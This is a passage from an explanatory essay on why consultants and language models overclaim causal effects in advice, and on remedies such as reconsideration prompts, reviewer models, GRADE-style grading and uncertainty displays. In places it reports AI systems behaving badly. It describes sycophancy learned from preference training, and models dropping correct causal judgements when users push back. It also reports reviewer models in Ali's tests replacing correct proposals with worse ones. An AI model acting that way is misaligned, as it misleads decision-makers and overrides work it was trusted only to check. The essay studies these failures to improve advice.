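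Accountability can also make judgement worse. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people who expect to answer to an audience tend to move towards its views if they know them, and think more self-critically if they don't. A consultant whose client has already announced a rollout knows what the client thinks. Okumura's models were in a similar position when the prompt mentioned a supervisor's order.

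The analysts' role may have helped too. They wrote policy-neutral assessments and left decisions to others, so nobody asked them for a recommendation. If asking for one encourages overclaiming, this would have protected them. The study can't separate that effect from those of accountability and of colleagues and managers reviewing each draft.

Feedback is a weaker explanation for the analysts' good calibration, because intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes expect that regular scoring would make the analysts bolder by showing them how often they were right. Weather forecasters and bridge players, who find out quickly whether they were right, are very well calibrated. In a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

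Learning the outcome is much less useful for checking causal claims than for checking predictions. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained. A consultant who recommends a tool finds out whether the client did well afterwards, but not how the client would have done without it. Similarly, when a patient recovers, neither the patient nor the doctor has much reason to question the doctor's original judgement, although the patient might have recovered anyway. Without a comparison group, experience can make advisers more confident about causes but no more accurate.

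### People and models compared

The comparison below combines findings from very different tasks, because no study has given consultants, analysts and language models the same business evidence and then asked each to reconsider.

| | Human advisers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Fees, commissions, careers and reputations | No fee or career, but developers train them towards answers that people prefer |
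| Feedback | Clear for forecasts that someone scores, poor for the effects of advice | Ratings during training, usually before anyone could know how the advice turned out |
| Liability | Advisers can lose clients or jobs, and clients can sometimes sue | None for the model, but courts can hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell people |
| Response to a request to reconsider | Often defend the original position | Often change the answer, for better or worse |

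Financial incentives explain part of what stock analysts do, but a model can produce a similar contrast without them. It may simply answer each question in the form the user requested, so the resemblance is not evidence that models distort their advice strategically. People's preference for confident advisers may make both consultants and models sound more confident, since it can affect consultants' fees and the ratings that developers use in training.

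Liability gives a human adviser a reason to add caveats, though not necessarily to change the advice. McKinsey disclaims any causal link in its reports and still tells companies to invest. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the cost falls on the company that uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares. A company worried about such cases might add a standard warning to every answer, but that would not give the manager a specific reason for doubt.

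The clearest difference is in how people and models respond to a challenge. McKinsey stood by its findings, and many of Tetlock's experts explained away their mistakes. Okumura's models mostly went back to cautious answers after one follow-up message about causal relationships. But in Geng and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave up correct causal judgements when users disputed them. The situations also differ, because McKinsey was answering critics in public with its reputation at stake, while a model was answering one user in private. A manager should ask either a consultant or a model for the specific reason behind an answer, because the consultant may hold firm to protect a reputation and the model may back down only because the user disagreed.

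## What readers and raters reward

People's preference for confident advisers could affect both consultants and language models, but experiments on human advice suggest that this preference is narrower than advisers may think. People rate advisers lower for sounding unsure, but they often accept advice that includes a clear statement of uncertainty.

### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

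The rule works if advisers are confident because they know more, but it fails if anyone can sound confident without penalty. Suppose two advisers pick the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. One gave each stock a 70% chance and the other gave each 95%. The average squared error is 0.21 for the first adviser and 0.27 for the second, who would have done better by always answering 50%, which gives 0.25. Someone who followed the rule would still choose the second adviser.

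In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people sell advice to customers. The advisers were overconfident when each was paired with one customer, and more so when they competed for customers, even when some advisers were better than others. Their overconfidence helped them sell. AI companies also compete for users, but these experiments involved only human advisers.

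Other research has found that people prefer overconfident advisers, at least when they cannot easily check the advisers' accuracy. Clients usually cannot easily check causal advice, because they never see what would have happened if they had ignored it.

### Sounding unsure and stating a probability

An adviser can confidently give an uncertain forecast. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated how confident the adviser sounded from how certain the advice was. In its 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as baseball games. Some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, some began with "I am not sure, but I think", and some gave the Cubs a 57% chance (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth Review, 2020).

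People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure". But they rated advisers who gave a probability, a range of scores or a phrase such as "more likely" at least as highly as those who gave certain advice. The exception was "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. When they had to choose between two advisers, most people chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

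When an adviser says "I am not sure", the client may wonder whether someone else would know more. The adviser can say "There is a 57% chance" with complete confidence, because it describes the game rather than the adviser. Lohre (2020) similarly distinguishes between uncertainty from a lack of knowledge and uncertainty from randomness in the world, and suggests that people may find the second kind more acceptable.

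*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 later studies, with 17,615 people, that measured whether participants followed advice. Participants made their own forecast and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, the guess might be 45 total points, and half the participants might also learn that there was a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. In all but one study, those who saw a range followed the advice more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A range may make people more likely to follow advice by showing them when their own guess is unreasonable.

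These results are compatible with Price and Stone's, because both of their advisers gave probabilities and the students were choosing between moderate and extreme ones. The audience also matters. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself involved little uncertainty.

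It is less clear whether people would accept uncertainty about causes as readily. Everyone knows that a ball game can go either way, but whether a tool works is already a fact, so a client might take an adviser's doubt as ignorance. The adviser could avoid this by being definite about the evidence: "These figures can't show whether the tool works, because well-run firms are more likely to buy it, but a pilot with a comparison group could." This expresses as much doubt about the tool as "I'm not sure the tool works", which sounds weak, but it includes a reason the client can check. Gaertig and Simmons did not test causal claims, so it is only a guess that people would prefer the longer answer.

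### Removing the word "cause"

Writers can also avoid sounding unsure by using words such as "predicts", which leave the causal claim unstated. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) tested how readers respond to such wording, using abstracts they wrote for two fictional non-experimental studies. One study linked children's scientific reasoning in kindergarten to whether they went to college, and the other linked third-grade reading scores to a test eight years later. Each abstract had a causal version, with words such as "causes", and a statistical version that used "predicts" instead. Both versions of an abstract ended with the same policy recommendation, such as more and better science teaching for young children.

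The 142 participants were mostly academic psychologists and doctoral students. Each read the causal version of one abstract and the statistical version of the other, and rated both from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Causal wording | Statistical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the design and analysis | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| Support for the recommendation, both abstracts | 2.07 | 2.24 |
| Support for the recommendation, science abstract | 1.94 | 2.31 |
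| Support for the recommendation, reading abstract | 2.20 | 2.18 |

The difference in perceived quality was about as large when the researchers counted only the first abstract each person read, so it didn't depend on seeing both kinds of wording. The difference may also be partly justified, because a study that adjusts for only three background factors is poor at estimating an effect but may be acceptable for making a prediction.

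That defence does not apply to the recommendation. Whichever verb the abstract uses, more science teaching will send more children to college only if scientific reasoning affects their chances of going. Psychologists adopted statistical wording to discourage causal conclusions, but it did not make these readers more sceptical of the recommendation. The evidence that it made them less sceptical is weak, because the overall increase in acceptance was statistically significant only in the full sample and came entirely from the science abstract.

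When Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language, 53 participants answered "both". The researchers suspect that many of them read "predict" as a causal word. This question was also the study's attention check, so the planned exclusions left only 55 participants. Their ratings followed the same pattern. Few readers were badly misled, since the average rating for support was close to "weakly" under either wording.

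The title refers to a type of medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) next to a mound that was easier to defend (the motte). By analogy, a researcher can benefit from an interesting causal claim, then retreat to the correlation when someone objects. In its reports on diversity, McKinsey similarly urges companies to invest but disclaims any causal link.

Removing the word "cause" doesn't remove the causal message if the advice stays the same. A manager who told a model to avoid causal language might get "the tool predicts success, so roll it out" instead of "the tool raises success rates, so roll it out". Both versions imply that the tool works, but the first might make the analysis look better, and software that checks answers by counting causal verbs would pass it.

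### How training can amplify a preference

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually give it preference training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods train the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

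One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. Okumura cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations higher than more accurate ones.

In principle, training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. The usual mathematical account gives the model a reward for preferred answers and a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. At the best balance between the two, the odds of a confident answer over a hedged one are

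new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over an equally good hedged one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the model originally wrote both kinds equally often. If β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes the confident answer 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance exactly, and raters judge many other qualities at once. But the example shows that a model could be nearly always confident even if its raters only slightly preferred confidence.

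### How reward models score hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. A reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones should score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five models instead tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

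The researchers then found and removed a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones. After this change, the models tended to score plain answers higher on questions they had originally judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. So the models already contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty for hedging had hidden it.

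Other work suggests that reward models favour confidence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), adding a higher confidence rating to an answer raises its score even when nothing else changes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes older research in which plain statements scored highest, statements with strengthening words scored lower, and statements with weakening words got negative scores. Action items are usually written as plain statements.

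Caveats also make an answer longer. An older reward model in Fein and colleagues' test gave long answers higher scores, but several newer ones gave them lower scores, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. These newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A careful answer could therefore lose points both for expressing doubt and for being longer.

However, the hedge in these tests, "I'm not entirely sure", gives no reason for the doubt and is close to the phrase that people marked advisers down for in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. Nobody seems to have tested whether reward models also penalise a specific reason for doubt, such as the possibility that well-run firms are more likely to buy the tool. The reward models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are private, so outsiders can't check whether they have the same bias.

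### Models before and after training

If the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant makes models overconfident, they should be better calibrated before it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the probability a model gave an answer and how often such answers were right rose from 6 to 22 percentage points. The gap grew for every model, with increases ranging from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 points for Gemma 3 4B. About 13 of the 16 added points came from the training, and the rest from putting the question in a chat format.

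The models also became slightly more accurate, so they had not lost knowledge. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the average gap was already 39 points before training and rose to 61 afterwards. Text predictors are therefore also unreliable judges of their own answers, at least when they have to state their confidence.

This comparison does not isolate preference training, because chat models usually also learn from examples of good answers. Such examples could raise confidence by teaching a model to commit to one answer, even if no rater preferred confident answers. Some developers of open models release a version from each stage of training, and researchers could use these to separate the two effects. They would also need to measure causal claims, since a model can be overconfident about quiz questions without overclaiming causes.

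### Whether helpfulness suppresses honesty

Okumura argues that models become less cautious about causal claims when they give advice because two aims of their training, helpfulness and honesty, conflict. On this account, a request for a plan leads the model to be helpful by leaving out doubts it could otherwise express. Okumura considers this a subtle form of sycophancy, but acknowledges that the experiment covered only the models' answers, not their internal processes.

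The research on reward models makes part of Okumura's account plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models' caution depended on the type of request. A uniform penalty for hedging should have made them less cautious in their academic answers too, yet they named a specific reason for doubt in nearly all of those. For the account to work, training would have to encourage caveats in an analysis but discourage them in a plan. Raters may well have this preference, since a paragraph about confounders can seem irrelevant in a rollout plan, but nobody seems to have measured it.

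A simpler explanation is that the models answered the questions as asked. The academic prompts were questions about causes, while five of the advisory prompts were requests for help with a plan or a presentation. Either explanation could account for why the models became cautious again after a follow-up message about causal relationships. Either could also account for the similarity between the three companies' models, which may have had similar preference training but probably also learned from similar human texts.

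Language may also have affected the scores. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o expressed confidence or doubt, it mostly used weak expressions in Japanese and moderate or strong ones in English. Okumura's prompts were in Japanese, so some of the general reservations in the advisory answers may have been linguistic convention.

Researchers could test Okumura's explanation cheaply with public reward models. They would write two answers to a request for a plan and two to a request for an assessment of the same figures. The answers in each pair would differ only in one sentence, which names a confounder and appears in just one of them. If that sentence lowered the plan's score and raised the assessment's, the explanation would have its first direct support. If it lowered both scores, the penalty would be general and the academic answers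 would need another explanation. Showing the same pairs to human raters would reveal whether they share the reward models' preferences.

### Checking a wrong answer

Checking an answer can reveal a causal overclaim and reduce its harm, but it can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants estimated the probability of each one, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time.

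After the research, the participants were on average more confident in the consultant's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second group of recruits, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the consultant's claims, even if the conclusion was wrong. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but it did not improve their accuracy.

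The checking helped somewhat, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the two groups' final accuracy was 73% and 74%, about what they would have scored by always accepting the consultant's answer. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but such a small group can show little more than how much individuals vary.

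Confirmation bias may not explain the whole increase. A quick search may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a larger group to search for answers to the same questions without first seeing the consultant's answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and people might respond differently to a current one.

The researchers' other experiment suggests a partial remedy. In it, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an even older model, about similar problems, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the model's answer and was more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Similarly, Koriat's team found that people were better at judging whether their answers were right after writing down a reason against them.

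None of these questions was about whether an association was causal, which may be harder to check. A manager who looks up a tool that a model has recommended will probably find vendors' stories about customers who bought it and did well. Because each story seems to support the recommendation, twenty minutes of reading could make the manager much more confident, but the stories are a biased selection and would add almost no evidence. It would be more useful to look for a trial, or at least a comparison with similar firms that did not buy the tool.

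## Prompts and answer formats that keep uncertainty in advice

When a causal claim is uncertain, good advice must make the uncertainty clear to the person deciding and still leave them knowing what to do next. Replying only that correlation is not causation conveys the uncertainty but leaves the person without a next step. A detailed rollout plan with a general warning at the top gives next steps but doesn't make the uncertainty clear. Researchers have tried several remedies, from adding one sentence to the conversation to grading the evidence and the advice separately. They have usually measured either whether people understand the uncertainty or whether they know what to do, but not both, and have seldom tested causal claims.

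### A request to reconsider

In a second experiment, Okumura ran the six advisory prompts ten more times with each of the four models. After each answer, Okumura sent one more message in the same conversation: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The same judge model scored the answers before and after this message.

| Model | Cautious answers before the message | Cautious answers after it |
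|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 56 of 60 (93.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 8 of 60 (13.3%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |

Okumura concludes that asking for advice makes models less cautious about causation but doesn't remove their ability to be cautious. The message did not mention confounders or reverse causation, so the models came up with those themselves. But it did name the missing topic, as the academic prompts had, so it came close to asking for the specific doubts that earn points. A neutral message, such as "Please think about this again", would have shown how much of the recovery came from naming the topic, but Okumura tested only one wording. Okumura also didn't test sending the message together with the advisory prompt, as would happen if a company added it to a model's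 standing instructions.

The message works well on the first test. There is no evidence on the second, because nobody scored whether the advice changed. A model could name a confounder and then repeat its rollout plan word for word, as the models in Geng and colleagues' tests often named a flaw and endorsed the claim anyway. No scenario included a good randomised trial, which the same message might lead a model to doubt.

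Another weakness of the message is that the user has to know to send it. A manager who hasn't already noticed the problem won't think to ask about causes and will paste the first answer into a board paper. A company could send the message automatically, but the manager would then have two answers to reconcile.

A more useful request would ask how another explanation would affect the plan: "What else could explain these figures, and what would you recommend if that explanation were right?" A model that kept the same plan would then have to justify it under the alternative explanation it had named. Nobody seems to have tested this wording, but wording clearly matters. In the summary experiments, a prompt asking for caution nearly eliminated causal claims, while an instruction to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralising more common.

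### Judging the question before answering it

Another approach is to make the model assess the evidence before it gives advice. Aggarwal tried this with the 12 models that had committed to a share-price forecast in 54.0% of cases when they saw a full panel of indicators. He added a one-paragraph instruction to classify whether the question was knowable before deciding how to act. With the full panel, the models then classified it as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. Across both the full panel and the bare question, they committed to a forecast in only 0.4% of the cases they had classified as irreducibly uncertain.

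Overall commitment with the full panel fell to 10.2%, with no measurable decline in performance on questions that the data could answer. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, and some models committed more often, apparently because they treated diligence as using the data they had been given. The first instruction therefore worked mainly because of its content, not its length.

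These figures imply that nearly all the remaining commitments came from cases the models had classified as knowable. When a model wrote down the right classification, its answer was almost always consistent with it. That is encouraging for causal advice, where the corresponding first step would be to state whether the data can show what the tool does. But share prices are easy to classify. A model may correctly label them as impossible to forecast and still fail to account for well-run firms being more likely to buy a tool.

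The right action also differs, because Aggarwal's models could pass by declining to answer, whereas a manager told only that the question can't be settled from these figures has no plan. The model would have to follow its classification with suitable advice, such as running a pilot. No published experiment seems to have tested classification and advice together.

### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal used 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, to train a small model to decline unknowable questions. On the original 40 share-price cases, the trained model never committed to an answer, though with so few cases the true rate of committing could be as high as 9%. It still answered every matched question for which the data was sufficient.

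A model could achieve much of this by refusing every question about the future. To test for this, Aggarwal wrote questions about the future that can be answered, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and questions about the present that can't, such as the value of a die that someone has rolled and covered. The trained model answered 96% of the predictable future questions and declined every unanswerable question about the present, so it had learned more than to refuse questions about the future.

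But the habit, like the model's accuracy, depended on the prompt. The model from one training run separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly when the prompt left space for reasoning, and not at all when it required only a decision and a probability. Under the stricter prompt, models from most runs asked for a web search, which can't find a future price, rather than committing to an answer. A version trained on 516 cases did worse. In one run it committed to an answer on all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather, with probabilities that averaged 18.5 points from 50%.

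Aggarwal concludes that the habit holds when the format leaves room to reason, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the prompt for the 40 share-price cases, the sentence of reasoning comes after the decision, and a model that writes one token at a time can't base a decision on a sentence it hasn't written yet. The request for reasons may itself have been a cue. Until someone tests these explanations separately, a company that trains a model to be cautious should test it in the exact format its software will use.

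### A second model as reviewer

Okumura suggests having one model write the proposal and another audit its causal claims, because a model that has just written a proposal may tend to support it. Okumura did not test this design, and no one else seems to have tested it on causal claims. The second experiment slightly weakens the argument for it, since most models became cautious again in the same conversation where they had written the proposal.

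*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) is the closest test, and its results are mixed. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed proposals for invented policy problems. Each problem had seven options, a rule the choice had to satisfy, and a score for choosing among the options that satisfied it. When the reviewer's recommendation took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

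Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer correctly documented that the proposal broke the rule and the replacement did not. This protected every correct proposal and fixed as many rule-breaking ones as unrestricted review had. It also blocked improvements to proposals that followed the rule but weren't the best choice. In a second set of problems, unrestricted reviewers had replaced 51% (Qwen) and 88% (Mistral) of such proposals with the best option.

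Giving the reviewer models an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate a proposal helped only Qwen, which kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases, although escalation was the option for comparisons they could not verify.

Reviewing causal claims would be harder, because Ali's software could check the reviewer's evidence against the data, but no program can confirm from two success rates that good management explains the difference. Letting the reviewer comment on a plan would therefore be safer than letting it rewrite one. It could list the causal claims the plan depends on and the evidence for each, and leave the decision to the manager.

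A reviewer model from a different company may be less independent than it seems. *Pramana* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a different model can catch errors that a reviewer of the same kind misses, but adds that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. In Okumura's experiments, changing the question had a far larger effect than changing the model, so the reviewer's instructions probably matter more than which company made the model.

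### Separate grades for evidence and advice

Medical guideline panels have a format for giving firm advice while showing doubt about the evidence. Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates the recommendation as strong or conditional. A recommendation is strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and conditional when the balance is less clear.

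GRADE rates the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately, but the strength depends partly on the certainty. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), panels should generally make a strong recommendation only when certainty is high or moderate. A strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence is called discordant, and GRADE accepts it in five situations. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) include examples.

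| Situation | Strong advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is life-threatening and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease |
| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for a lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria |
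| Two options clearly work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is riskier or costlier | Against that option | Thyroid hormones for adults with a mild thyroid deficiency |
| The benefit is modest or uncertain and weak evidence suggests a catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In all five, the stakes or the alternatives justify firm advice even though the evidence is weak. The same is true of some business decisions. If two tools seem to work equally well and one costs half as much, "buy the cheaper one" can be a strong recommendation. The manager with the figures for the 200 firms is in none of these situations, so the advice to buy the tool should be conditional at most.

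Panels often break the rule. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines that used GRADE.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Discordant | Discordant ones that fit one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| American heart guidelines | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 of 232 |
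| American cancer guidelines | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 of 122 |
| Irish national guidelines | 151 | 96 (63.6%) | Most of the 78 that cited any studies |

The Irish rate is the highest, but probably not the most worrying. Half of the eight guidelines concerned emergencies, and most of the recommendations that the researchers could justify were for life-threatening situations. However, the panels themselves had not cited any of the five situations, so a doctor reading "strong" next to "very low" could not have known why. Another 18 of the 96 recommendations rested on no studies.

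Some of the unjustified cases are also harmless. Yao and colleagues give the example of a strong recommendation to calculate each patient's risks before heart valve surgery and discuss them with the patient, a practice few people would want to test in a trial. Most of the Irish recommendations that fitted none of the situations dealt with local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. The American organisations also use their own grading systems and had not adopted the rules by which Yao and colleagues judged them.

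Even so, in the heart guidelines, 113 of the 115 discordant recommendations based on expert opinion favoured doing something. Chong and colleagues mention earlier research on why panels make such recommendations. Some panel members doubt that conditional recommendations are worth making, and some fear that readers will ignore them. The fear has some basis, since countries adopt the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. Panels that want doctors to act therefore have a reason to sound firmer than the evidence justifies.

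GRADE thus passes the first test only partly. It keeps the uncertainty visible, but that doesn't reliably make the accompanying advice more cautious. The two grades do make mismatches easy to find, and neither team could have counted them otherwise. A language model that filled in both fields might produce the same mismatch as the panels, but nobody seems to have tested this. A third field, for the reason strong advice is justified despite weak evidence, would at least show the reader whether there is one.

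### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts have to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. This requirement comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the office's web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Each likelihood term has a fixed range; "likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

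Two estimates can give the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and anyone can be highly confident of that figure. An adviser might also put the chance that an unstudied tool works at 50%, but with low confidence, because a single good trial could move it to 5% or 95%. A client who hears only "50%" can't tell that more evidence would be useful for the tool but not for the coin.

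The ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence addresses a problem described in a National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels, which reports that senior officials were confused when a report did this. The paper also found that agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions or the possibility of deception. Labels such as "low confidence" therefore need a stated reason, much as caution about a causal claim does.

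Neither scale covers causation by itself. An analyst could say with high confidence that the next firm to adopt the tool will probably succeed, because 62% of adopters have succeeded, without knowing whether the tool helps. The statement has to be about the intervention, in this case how likely it is that buying the tool would raise this firm's chance of success.

Other parts of the directive fit advice better. Analysts should put the main message first, state any assumption on which the conclusion depends, and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations and name indicators that would change the judgement. They "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong. Under these rules, analysts should give a usable conclusion and state the doubts that remain, but the directive is an official standard and contains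 no evidence that following it improves decisions.

### How readers respond to visible uncertainty

Even if a model states its doubts, they may not affect the reader's decision in the right way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of hedges in the right and wrong places. It first added hedges only to the messages in which the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong messages, down from 59%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed (79% and 74%).

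In another version, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them were on wrong messages. Acceptance of these hedged wrong messages fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance. But acceptance of correct messages with a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong messages without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. If that rise is real, readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the message was right.

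This is a strong argument against adding the same warning to every answer. A reader who sees "correlation is not causation" under both a randomised trial and a vendor's success story can't tell from the warning which evidence is stronger, and may reject the good evidence too. Fine-tuning may produce better-placed hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) mentions a method that improved how well models' hedges matched their uncertainty. That would help only where the model is uncertain, and some models in earlier experiments were highly confident about causal links that did not exist.

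The wording of a hedge also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong AI answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, people gave human advisers lower ratings for saying they were not sure. The same phrase may therefore protect readers from wrong answers but make them like the adviser less, which would discourage companies from using it.

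Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment tested three graphical displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with each word shaded by the model's uncertainty about it. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

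| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to its correct answers. The diagram made people less sure of themselves, but they did fewer web searches and clicked fewer links. They may have checked less because seeing an argument laid out with its weak points already felt like checking it.

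The scores shown in the displays were unreliable because they came from the model, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Each display also used a different measure of uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the measure. Shading individual words would be particularly unhelpful for causal advice. In "the tool saves ten hours a week", a model might assign low confidence to "ten" and high confidence to "saves", even though "saves" makes the causal claim that should be marked as uncertain.

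Explanations have not worked well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain reported relying on the AI about as much as people who read no explanation (33.4 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50). But people in all groups were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI gave a high number for its certainty.

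Links to sources look more promising, with two reservations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both explanations and sources could also make people less willing to ask a follow-up question, which Okumura's remedy requires. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer, so a link to a vendor's success story could make people trust a poorly supported recommendation.

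No one seems to have published an experiment that labels AI advice by the kind of evidence behind it, such as "correlation only" or "randomised trial", and measures what people then do. In the closest experiment, Isch and colleagues added a note about study design to abstracts. Readers became more sceptical of the study but did not change their minds about what an intervention would achieve. A label may therefore need to explain what the weakness of the evidence means for the decision.

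### One answer rewritten

Suppose a manager gives a model the success rates of the 200 firms and asks what to do. The model replies, "Firms that adopt the tool are 1.6 times as likely to succeed. Roll it out across the company this quarter to gain the same advantage." The table illustrates how the reply could keep its uncertainty and still be useful. No model produced the table, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

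| Part | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Action | Don't buy the tool for the whole company yet. Plan a three-month pilot in half of your teams, chosen at random. |
| Evidence | Of 100 firms with the tool, 62 succeeded, compared with 38 of 100 without it. Certainty that the tool caused the difference is very low. |
| Main rival explanation | Well-run firms may be more likely to buy the tool, and they would have done better anyway. |
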